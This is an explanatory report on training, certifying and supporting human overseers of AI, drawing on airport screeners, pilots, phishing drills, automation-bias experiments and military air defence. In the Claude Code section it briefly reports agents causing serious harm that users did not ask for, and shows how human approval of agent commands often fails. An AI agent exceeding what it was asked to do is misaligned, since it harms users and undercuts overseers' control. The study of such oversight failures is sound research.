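These results have three limitations. The researchers withheld the detection rates for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many more bombs a trained screener would find. They measured practice time only for X-Ray Tutor and relied on what the airports reported for the other programs. Adrian Schwaninger, who co-wrote much of this research, is affiliated with X-Ray Tutor's supplier.

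### Do the gains last, and do they carry over to new threats?

The improvement continued for as long as the screeners kept practising. After about 50 hours, or almost three years at 20 minutes a week, further practice mainly maintains performance, according to Merks and Schwaninger (2019) in *Science & Security*. The experiments had no group that stopped practising, so they cannot show how quickly the skill would fade.

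Half of the weapons in the test at the two airports were not in X-Ray Tutor's image library but resembled weapons that were. After three months, screeners had improved on these weapons by 0.92 standard deviations at one airport and 1.24 at the other, compared with 1.19 and 1.77 on the weapons they had practised with. About 70 to 80% of the gain carried over to weapons of a similar shape.

Training seems to help less with weapons that look different from those used in practice. In 2004, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search for knives in cluttered bags over five practice sessions. They became better at recognising knives but no better at scanning the bags, and their performance fell when unfamiliar knives appeared. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the experiment involved 16 young volunteers, and changing the size of the knives was enough to undo their improvement. University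 at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) reports that J. David Smith and colleagues also found a large drop in performance when they replaced the practice images with new ones from the same categories.

These findings are compatible if trainees mostly learn particular shapes. An airport would then have to keep adding new weapons to the library, and its screeners would still be poorly prepared for any design missing from it. Learning what harmless objects look like may help. In a simulated baggage search, people who practised without any targets later detected targets better than people who had practised looking for them.

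### Testing screeners while they work

Many airports also test screeners during their ordinary work with threat image projection, which inserts fictional weapons into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a weapon, they press a button and immediately learn whether it was fictional. These images work like seeded errors. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to discussions of radar operators and factory inspectors in the 1960s.

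*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives two reasons for inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on how well they detect weapons. Overseers of a very reliable AI system would have both problems.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether screeners' scores on fictional weapons are a good measure of their performance. They analysed 1.2 million fictional weapons shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional weapons had almost 50% higher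 odds of finding the real item, equivalent to finding about 85% of items instead of 79%.

This link, which was missing in the RAPT trial of hazard perception training, justifies using the scores to decide who needs help. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and screeners often have to pass recertification before they return to X-ray work.

Fair decisions about individuals require a lot of data, though. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison of groups, required an average of 125 images per screener within half a year. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for an individual, required 214, and reaching 0.9 required 481. The average screener saw 345 in that time, too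 few to reach 0.9.

By a standard formula, if a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Doubling the 125 images would therefore raise the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, but the gains shrink as the test gets longer.

The scores have other weaknesses. They count only hits, so a screener could raise their score by stopping more bags. Average scores rose over the four years, possibly because screeners began to recognise the images. Researchers had earlier found that about a third of such images look unrealistic, and screeners did better on fictional weapons than in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues did not test whether threat image projection itself makes people better at the job, although more practice and feedback could well help.

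### What airline pilots remember

Airline pilots are highly trained overseers of automation. Most of the time, computers steer the aircraft and follow the route while the pilots monitor them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which flying skills pilots keep under these conditions in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They asked 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, to fly a simulator with various systems switched off.

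The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer turned off. They found navigation much harder. Without the flight computer, seven pilots misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one made no significant mistake. Nearly all the pilots could operate the old navigation equipment, so their main difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

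Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of failures and made instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left assigned course or altitude, or triggered a stall warning | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong heading on one display | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
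| Wrong airspeed on all displays | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not act on it in time. With the slow altimeter, all five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. Nearly every pilot would have passed a test that measured only whether they noticed a failure.

Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine. The groups are too small to show that the practice was useless. Casner and colleagues suggest that it may have covered only a few familiar failures. A regular check that used the same few failures would not reveal whether pilots could handle unfamiliar ones.

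Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They may have lost the skill because they had stopped following the computer's work closely. But people whose minds wander may simply navigate less well, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Pilots' skills faded in the same pattern before modern cockpits. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated. American rules reflect this difference. Pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments. Casner and colleagues recommend practicing navigation and fault-finding more often, and cite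 evidence that computer-based simulators could help maintain these skills. Their experiment tested what pilots had retained, so it does not show how much simulator training would help.

The same problem arises wherever automation leaves a skill necessary but rarely used. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, compares this situation to military tasks that a soldier may never have to perform for real. A radiologist who relies on an AI tool to find bleeds could lose some of the ability to notice when the tool misses one.

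### Why phishing training did so little

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers commonly train staff with an annual online course and with simulated phishing emails that show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied both methods at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation.

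The experiment included 19,789 employees, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw some kind of lesson if they clicked the link, while those in the control group saw an error page that did not mention phishing.

Employees in the training groups had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The annual course had no visible benefit, since people who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

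The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see the click rate fall by 29 percentage points, and might credit the drop to a training course that had no effect. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

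Few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had seen one but not finished it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because employees who completed a plain page of advice did no better than those who didn't. But the difference could still be self-selection, because employees had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson, which may have picked out more careful people than the plain page did.

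Other large trials are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found that a voluntary training page did not help people recognise later attacks and may have made them more vulnerable. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. A later study by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit, according to Ho and colleagues, but emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing the next test worked equally well. The study also found that training could make employees overconfident.

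Mindfulness training may protect people from phishing better than teaching them rules for spotting it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. The group trained in mindfulness was less susceptible to phishing than the group that learned rules or the group that had no training.

### When does training work?

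Realistic practice and quick feedback may be necessary for training to work, but phishing training shows that they are not enough. Simulated phishing emails arrive in employees' real inboxes, and the lesson appears seconds after the mistake.

One obvious difference is the amount of practice. Half a year of weekly sessions with X-Ray Tutor adds up to roughly 4,000 to 8,000 images, while the hospital staff received eight emails in eight months. The amount of practice alone doesn't explain the results, because the screeners who used conventional programs were supposed to practise for just as long and improved little or not at all. X-Ray Tutor probably worked better because its examples were more varied and became harder as people learned, but the experiments did not test these features separately.

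Practice cases also have to resemble the ones people will face at work. Screeners improved most on weapons they had practised with, somewhat less on similar ones, and perhaps not at all on very different ones. Practising a few standard failures did not visibly help the pilots with other failures. This suggests that AI overseers would benefit more from practising on the system they will supervise, as in the onboarding lessons for photographs of traffic lights, than from a general course.

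Feedback should cover correct decisions as well as mistakes. X-Ray Tutor gives it after every image. In a typical phishing simulation, only about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% learned nothing that month, and many of them later fell for another email. Feedback can also mislead. When screeners learn from threat image projection that a suspicious object is not one of its fictional weapons, they may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Some AI overseers would rarely get accurate feedback. A recruiter, for example, seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

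Training is more likely to work if the things people have to spot stay similar over time. All the bombs in the two airport experiments had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source, and the results apply only to bombs of that kind. Phishing emails can take almost any form, and criminals can change them as soon as people learn to recognise them. An AI system's mistakes are somewhere in between, since they may follow a pattern until the developer updates the model.

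Repeated testing shows who needs help and whether a skill is fading, but it doesn't teach people much by itself. Screeners at one airport took the same test three times while using a conventional training program, and their scores did not improve. Tests may help more if they lead to targeted practice, as European rules for screeners require.

Finally, people need enough time and attention to use what they have learned. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) cites a study in which screeners' hit rates began to fall after only ten minutes when the workload was high. The European Union limits X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods. Hospital employees, by contrast, handled email alongside their other work,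 and security was not their main concern. Spare time alone isn't enough, since some of the pilots used the time automation gave them to think about something else.

### Why a good safety record doesn't prove that licences work

These studies show that some training works, but they do not show the effect of certification. None compared certified screeners or pilots with uncertified ones, which would be difficult because the law bars uncertified people from these jobs.

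Aviation also has many other protections. Some baggage scanners automatically mark areas that might contain explosives, and staff search suspicious bags by hand or test them for traces. Pilots have a copilot and alarms for a faulty system or an approaching stall. To expose the weaknesses in the pilots' skills, Casner and colleagues had to disable the fault warnings and tell the copilot not to offer advice. On an ordinary flight, those safeguards might have caught many of the same mistakes, and passengers would have landed safely even if the pilot's training hadn't worked.

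## What can the design of the system and the job achieve?

Airline pilots and baggage screeners train far more than most overseers of AI will, yet they still miss things when their workload is high or their instruments are misleading, so part of the problem is the job itself. To let fewer AI errors through, an employer can train the overseers and also change what they see, how many cases they get, when the AI's answer appears and what happens when they disagree with it.

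### What limits a skilled overseer

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight in the European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025):

- The system will operate only under the conditions its developers planned for, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Automation doesn't influence human judgement, and a decision no longer counts as automated once a person supervises the system.
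- Overseers have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system.
- People and machines make better decisions together, explanations improve oversight, and oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.
- Overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

Most of these assumptions are about the system or the employer, so training overseers would not correct them. Because the list is guidance rather than an experiment, it doesn't show how often each assumption fails or how much harm results.

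Overseers have little reason to keep checking an AI that seldom fails, so they may be slow to notice when it gets somewhat worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with aids that could become less reliable without warning. People were less likely to report a small drop in reliability from 90% than from 75%.

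Long watches add to the problem because vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines quickly. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of studies in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Performance got worse within 5 to 15 minutes of starting the task. Among lifeguards, experience affected the size of the decline but did not eliminate it.

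Sharpe and colleagues suspect that biology limits how well people can sustain attention, since even experienced meditators, who train their attention, eventually lapse. They think waiting for a reliable machine to fail is perhaps the worst use of human attention, and that employers should rotate staff and divide the work differently instead of asking people to concentrate harder. Cameras that warn distracted drivers and fictional weapons in baggage scans are other attempts to address lapses through design.

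Other researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate the decline, because experienced staff can compensate with their knowledge of the situation. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil also reduce the decline substantially, so the limit is not completely fixed. Sharpe and colleagues call for trials that compare measures such as rotation with attempts to improve people's attention. Until someone runs them, the evidence that attention fails is stronger than the evidence that any particular redesign works better than training.

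Reviewing outputs at a desk is less passive than watching a control panel, but the number of cases can have a similar effect. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were about how people experience the job, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

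Overseers also need information that the AI lacks, or at least a way to check its answer. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 people predicted how well American students had done in a maths test. Some participants could adjust a recommendation from an algorithm or another person before submitting it, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

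The participants had little chance of doing better than the algorithm. They saw the same nine facts about each student that it had used, and nobody told them during the experiment whether their predictions were right. Most were young people in Switzerland judging students in another country's school system. A teacher who knew the students might have improved on the algorithm, but a course on automation bias would not have given the participants that knowledge.

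Finally, the job can make it easier to agree than to disagree. RisCanvi is a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Yet only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high-risk went on to reoffend. An official who changes a rating needs a second person's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes accepting the rating the quickest way to finish a case.

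The two percentages don't show how many ratings the officials should have changed. A high-risk rating can be reasonable even if the prisoner doesn't reoffend, and the 18% leaves out everyone the system rated lower risk. But the officials disagree with the system so rarely that they probably aren't adding much judgement of their own.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

Workload is a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission for many of these commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

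Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan may be easier to improve than a command, or people may think harder about one important decision than about many minor ones. Also, 62% of users have at some point reduced the number of requests by bypassing the prompts or clicking "don't ask again" for a type of command.

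Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue made detection worse, but it can't be the main reason people missed dangerous commands, since they missed about 83% of them even when they had seen few requests. Some may not have understood the command, and some may not have cared, because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. Developers working on their own projects might do better.

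An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers rejected only six that the automated check would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the human review would have added almost nothing.

This is a company's evidence about its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rate. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users could choose between the modes, so self-selection may explain some of the difference.

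Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If that leaves each user with a few important decisions a day, users may give those decisions the attention they already give to plans.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's answer can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people don't move far enough. One remedy is to ask overseers to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an easy answer.

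Agudo and colleagues tested the idea with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Half saw the system's assessment first and could confirm or modify it before giving their own judgement. The other half judged first and then saw the assessment.

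On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, 43.2% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

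In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, of which the AI got three wrong. Again, people judged more accurately before they saw the AI's mistake. After seeing the AI's assessment, 31.3% of those who had first judged without it and 29.5% of the others got all three of the AI's mistaken cases right.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who judged first in the original experiment, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 accepted the AI's wrong one, and 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. When the AI's mistake swayed people, it mostly moved them from a clear judgement to a compromise. That could still do harm in a real case, because a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one is often wrong too.

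Agudo and colleagues describe earlier experiments with more encouraging results. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who committed to an answer before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less often and made better choices, but still showed some automation bias. Green and Chen had people predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Predictions were most accurate when people made one before seeing the algorithm's assessment and another afterwards.

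Asking for an early judgement may be more useful if the overseer can't quietly revise it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should then give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement. In their first experiment, this would have sent at least 66% of the AI's errors to the third party.

It would also have created a lot of extra work. Only 35.1% of the people who judged first were right on both cases that the AI got right. If their two judgements were independent, they were right about 59% of the time on each case, so the third party would have had to review around 41% of the AI's correct assessments. The researchers had made the cases somewhat ambiguous on purpose, and professionals would probably disagree with a good AI less often. Judging every case from scratch also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

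### Warnings, highlights and explanations

On-screen warnings can help or harm, depending on what they warn about. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment, telling people that the AI made mistakes helped them catch more of its errors. Many systems instead warn people about the case they are judging.

*Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 214 university teachers marked the same student paper. Each teacher received a report from an invented AI detector, which put the share of AI-written content at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper lower marks, including for originality, language and logical structure.

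Half of the reports also highlighted four sentences in red for manual review. The sentences were conventional but contained no obvious mistakes. For several of the marks, red sentences and a high percentage together had an effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. The highlighting also made teachers more inclined to intervene, for example by asking the student to explain how they wrote the paper.

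Du and colleagues tested only one paper and two extreme percentages, and only 7.5% of the teachers had used such a detector before. Teachers could also reasonably mark down a paper for originality if a student had not written it. A lower mark for logical structure is harder to justify, because structure does not depend on who wrote the text.

The red sentences worked much like an explanation, because they seemed to show what the detector based its conclusion on. But the percentage was invented, so they couldn't be evidence for it. Explanations can therefore make people more confident in a wrong answer. An explanation helps an overseer tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different when the AI is wrong, for instance by revealing that the AI relied on a smudge on a scan.

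The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against assuming that explanations improve oversight but still recommends that systems provide them. These positions are compatible because an overseer may need an explanation to challenge a decision and still not challenge it. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops also wanted to understand how the AI reached its grades. An employer should test whether such information helps overseers catch errors, since people may like an explanation that misleads them.

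### Checking an AI that knows more than you do

Overseers increasingly have to judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of these methods are protocols, which set out the steps an evaluator follows or the help they get.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested simple protocols in two experiments and found no overall advantage in either. In the main experiment, people with and without the protocol became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs, may lead people to look for reasons to agree with the AI when they do their own research.

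They also reanalysed earlier work in which a simple protocol had seemed to help. The participants had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Suppose an overseer who does this knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the AI gets 10 of those 40 wrong. The overseer can correct all 10 and would look effective in an evaluation with this model. But if a later, stronger model gets all 40 right and makes mistakes only on the other 60, the overseer will correct none of them.

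Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply to the protocols and settings they tested and are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. Still, their work suggests testing any new protocol by whether it catches more errors than deferring to the model would, including when the questions get harder and the model gets better.

### Sending only some cases to people

If overseers add little on some cases, an employer can let the AI decide those and assign the overseers to the rest. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays. They read some X-rays with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither.

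The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists could make good use of information that the AI didn't have.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own impressions although both came partly from the same X-ray. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose a disease affects one patient in ten and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it. The shadow raises the probability of disease to about 31%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice, once from the X-ray and once from the AI's prediction, will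 arrive at 64%.

Given these mistakes, it was best for either the radiologist or the AI to decide most cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues note that working with AI would help radiologists benefit many more patients if they combined the two sources of information correctly, and that learning or further training could therefore be important. But they did not test such training. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, which may sometimes be wrong.

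Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a rule for whether the AI or a person should decide. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. If its estimates are well calibrated (for example, 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true), following the AI gives the right answer with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate answers correctly. The AI should decide when max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and a person should decide otherwise.

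If the AI is 95% sure about one group of statements and people who see its estimates get 88% of them right, the AI should decide those cases, because people make the decisions worse. If it is only 60% sure about another group and people get 70% right, people should decide those.

The researchers measured V(x) in an online fact-checking experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five policies and then tested all five. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The most accurate policy let the AI decide when it was confident and otherwise sent the statement to people along with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate made almost no difference, because it contains little information when the AI is uncertain. When people decided every case, however, they did significantly better with the AI's estimates than without them.

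The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In a 2026 update, the researchers estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would send far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. As models improve, people may add less accuracy on tasks like this one, where they have no information that the AI lacks.

If people review only the cases where the AI is unsure, nobody reviews its confident errors. A model's confidence may also become less well calibrated as cases change from year to year. Employers can guard against these problems by having people check a random sample of the automated cases. There may also be legal or moral reasons for a person to decide, which a measure of accuracy leaves out.

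### How would these changes compare with training?

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and overseers who review everything catch half the errors. The table compares three ways to improve on this.

| Change | AI errors | Detection rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Train the overseers | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Halve the AI's errors | 10 | 50% | 5 |
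| Review only 200 flagged outputs, which contain 16 of the errors | 20 | 80% of the flagged errors | 7.2 |

In the last row, overseers miss 3.2 of the 16 flagged errors, and the four unflagged errors get through because nobody looks at them.

The numbers are invented, and the ranking of the options depends on them. Training would match the better AI if it raised the detection rate to 75%. The gains from X-Ray Tutor suggest that an improvement that large is possible, though a short general course would be unlikely to achieve it.

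The better AI gives the best result only if overseers stay equally alert when errors become half as common. If they caught 20% of errors instead of 50%, eight errors would get through, as many as with training. The remaining errors might also be harder to spot than those the developers removed.

Reviewing only flagged outputs depends on the flags finding most of the errors and on overseers doing better with fewer cases. There is some reason to expect overseers to do better, since they would have five times as long for each output, and 8% of the outputs they saw would be wrong instead of 2%. But if they still caught only half of the errors they saw, 12 errors would get through, more than if nothing changed. Even at 80% detection, 10.4 errors would get through if the flagged group contained 12 errors instead of 16.

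Reviewing only the flagged outputs produces fewer false alarms. An overseer who wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs would reject about 20 of the 980 correct ones when reviewing everything, but only about four of the 184 correct ones in the flagged group.

The table also leaves out cost and counts every error as equally serious. A hospital that buys its AI can't halve the AI's error rate itself, but it can choose another supplier, and it may be able to arrange training for its overseers next month. It could also combine the better AI with trained overseers, in which case four errors would get through.

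### When design and training have to match

Aviation and air defence show how a design change can make existing training inadequate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares systems that do similar jobs but divide control between people and machines differently (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

Airbus aircraft have hard limits, which stop pilots from making changes that would damage the aircraft or make them lose control of it. Boeing's limits are soft, so the aircraft warns pilots but lets them exceed the limits. Both companies have very good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues don't consider either approach better. Each can fail if pilots don't know what the automation will do, or if they have lost the skills to take over from it.

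Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help prevent stalls, but did not explain the change well to pilots. The software played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed they would when it assessed the danger. Better training could have helped, but Boeing would first have had to tell airlines what their pilots needed to learn.

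Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The many alerts made it very hard for the crew to work out what was happening, and they stalled the aircraft. Investigators and commentators also worried that pilots who could usually rely on the automation had lost some of their flying skills. Almost every pilot in Casner's later experiment also had trouble with wrong airspeed readings.

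Kahn and colleagues' military example is closer to a comparison of training, because the equipment was so similar. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without a human command. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot in its guidance and relied on rote drills for training. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each target, often by hand, and taught them that parts of the system could fail.

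In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In some of the Patriot incidents, a person had confirmed the system's mistaken identification. But the Navy's approach did not prevent a deadlier mistake in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

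The Patriot crews trusted a wrong output, and the Vincennes crew failed to use a correct one. Teaching operators to be more sceptical might have prevented the Patriot crews' mistakes but not the Vincennes crew's. These few accidents can't show which service had the safer approach, especially since Patriot also has to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for human judgement.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, believes its crews needed much better training. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Training focused on certifying crews for duty and did too little to develop their skills. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the crew can't tell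 when to intervene.

Hawley wanted trainees to practise on difficult cases and learn when to trust the system. The Army Research Laboratory team made a similar recommendation and, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, deliberately asked for "expertise" instead of "training" to make clear that crews had to think critically and not just repeat drills. The Army later added incidents like those in Iraq to its courses, but Hawley found that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before they became proficient. In tests that departed from the script, crews kept making similar mistakes.

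Even so, Hawley doubts that training would be enough, and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a system reliably. Real targets were rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, there were 41,000 aircraft flights and nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop. If the system had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms for nine real attacks.

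The second aircraft shot down, a US Navy F-18, shows how hard it is to separate training from design. After the first accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. When a missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready caused one to fire. The missile on the screen was not real, and the interceptor shot down the F-18.

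The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. With more practice, the officer might have known without thinking what the order would do. If firing had required a separate command, the officer would not have needed to remember the mode, but the response to a real missile would have taken a few seconds longer.

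## What would an overseer's certificate have to test, and how would we know it worked?

Uber's test operator in Tempe had passed a written test and a driving test, and the US Army had certified its Patriot crews for duty. A useful certificate for AI overseers would have to test something those assessments missed, and someone would have to check whether its holders let fewer harmful errors through. Road safety research shows how to check this, but supervising an AI differs from driving in ways that change what the test should contain.

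### Where the comparison with driving fails

The lessons about self-selection and about the gap between knowledge and behaviour carry over well, but the tasks themselves are less alike.

Drivers steer and brake every few seconds, see the result and improve through practice, which may be why the DeKalb graduates soon lost their advantage. An overseer may only check outputs, and may approve hundreds of correct ones before a wrong one appears. If nobody points out the errors they missed, overseers may learn little from years of experience. Training could therefore matter more for overseers than for drivers.

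A missed AI error often leaves no trace, unlike a car crash, which police and insurers record. Suppose an AI gets 1% of its outputs wrong and overseers catch 60% of the errors. About 0.4% of the outputs they accept will be wrong, so an auditor who rechecks 1,000 of them will find only about four errors. Without audits or errors planted as tests, an organisation can hardly tell a good overseer from one who approves everything.

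Cars also change slowly enough that someone who learned to drive twenty years ago can drive a new one today, but an AI supplier may replace its model within months. The errors that overseers learned to look for may then disappear, and new ones may appear.

An AI may know more than the people who supervise it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. The leading model scored roughly 94% by 2026, up from 39% for the best GPT-4 result in late 2023. Out of 100 such questions, the model would correctly answer at least 29 that the expert got wrong, and the expert would correctly answer at most six that the model got wrong. An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would therefore introduce many more errors than they corrected. A certificate for this kind of work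 would have to test whether overseers know when to defer to the AI as well as when to overrule it.

### When certified overseers justify more AI

Driver education led some teenagers to start driving earlier, and certified overseers could similarly give an organisation a reason to use AI more widely. Wider use is one of lawmakers' aims. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that the EU's AI Act aims to promote the use of trustworthy AI, and that oversight is supposed to encourage organisations to adopt it by building trust.

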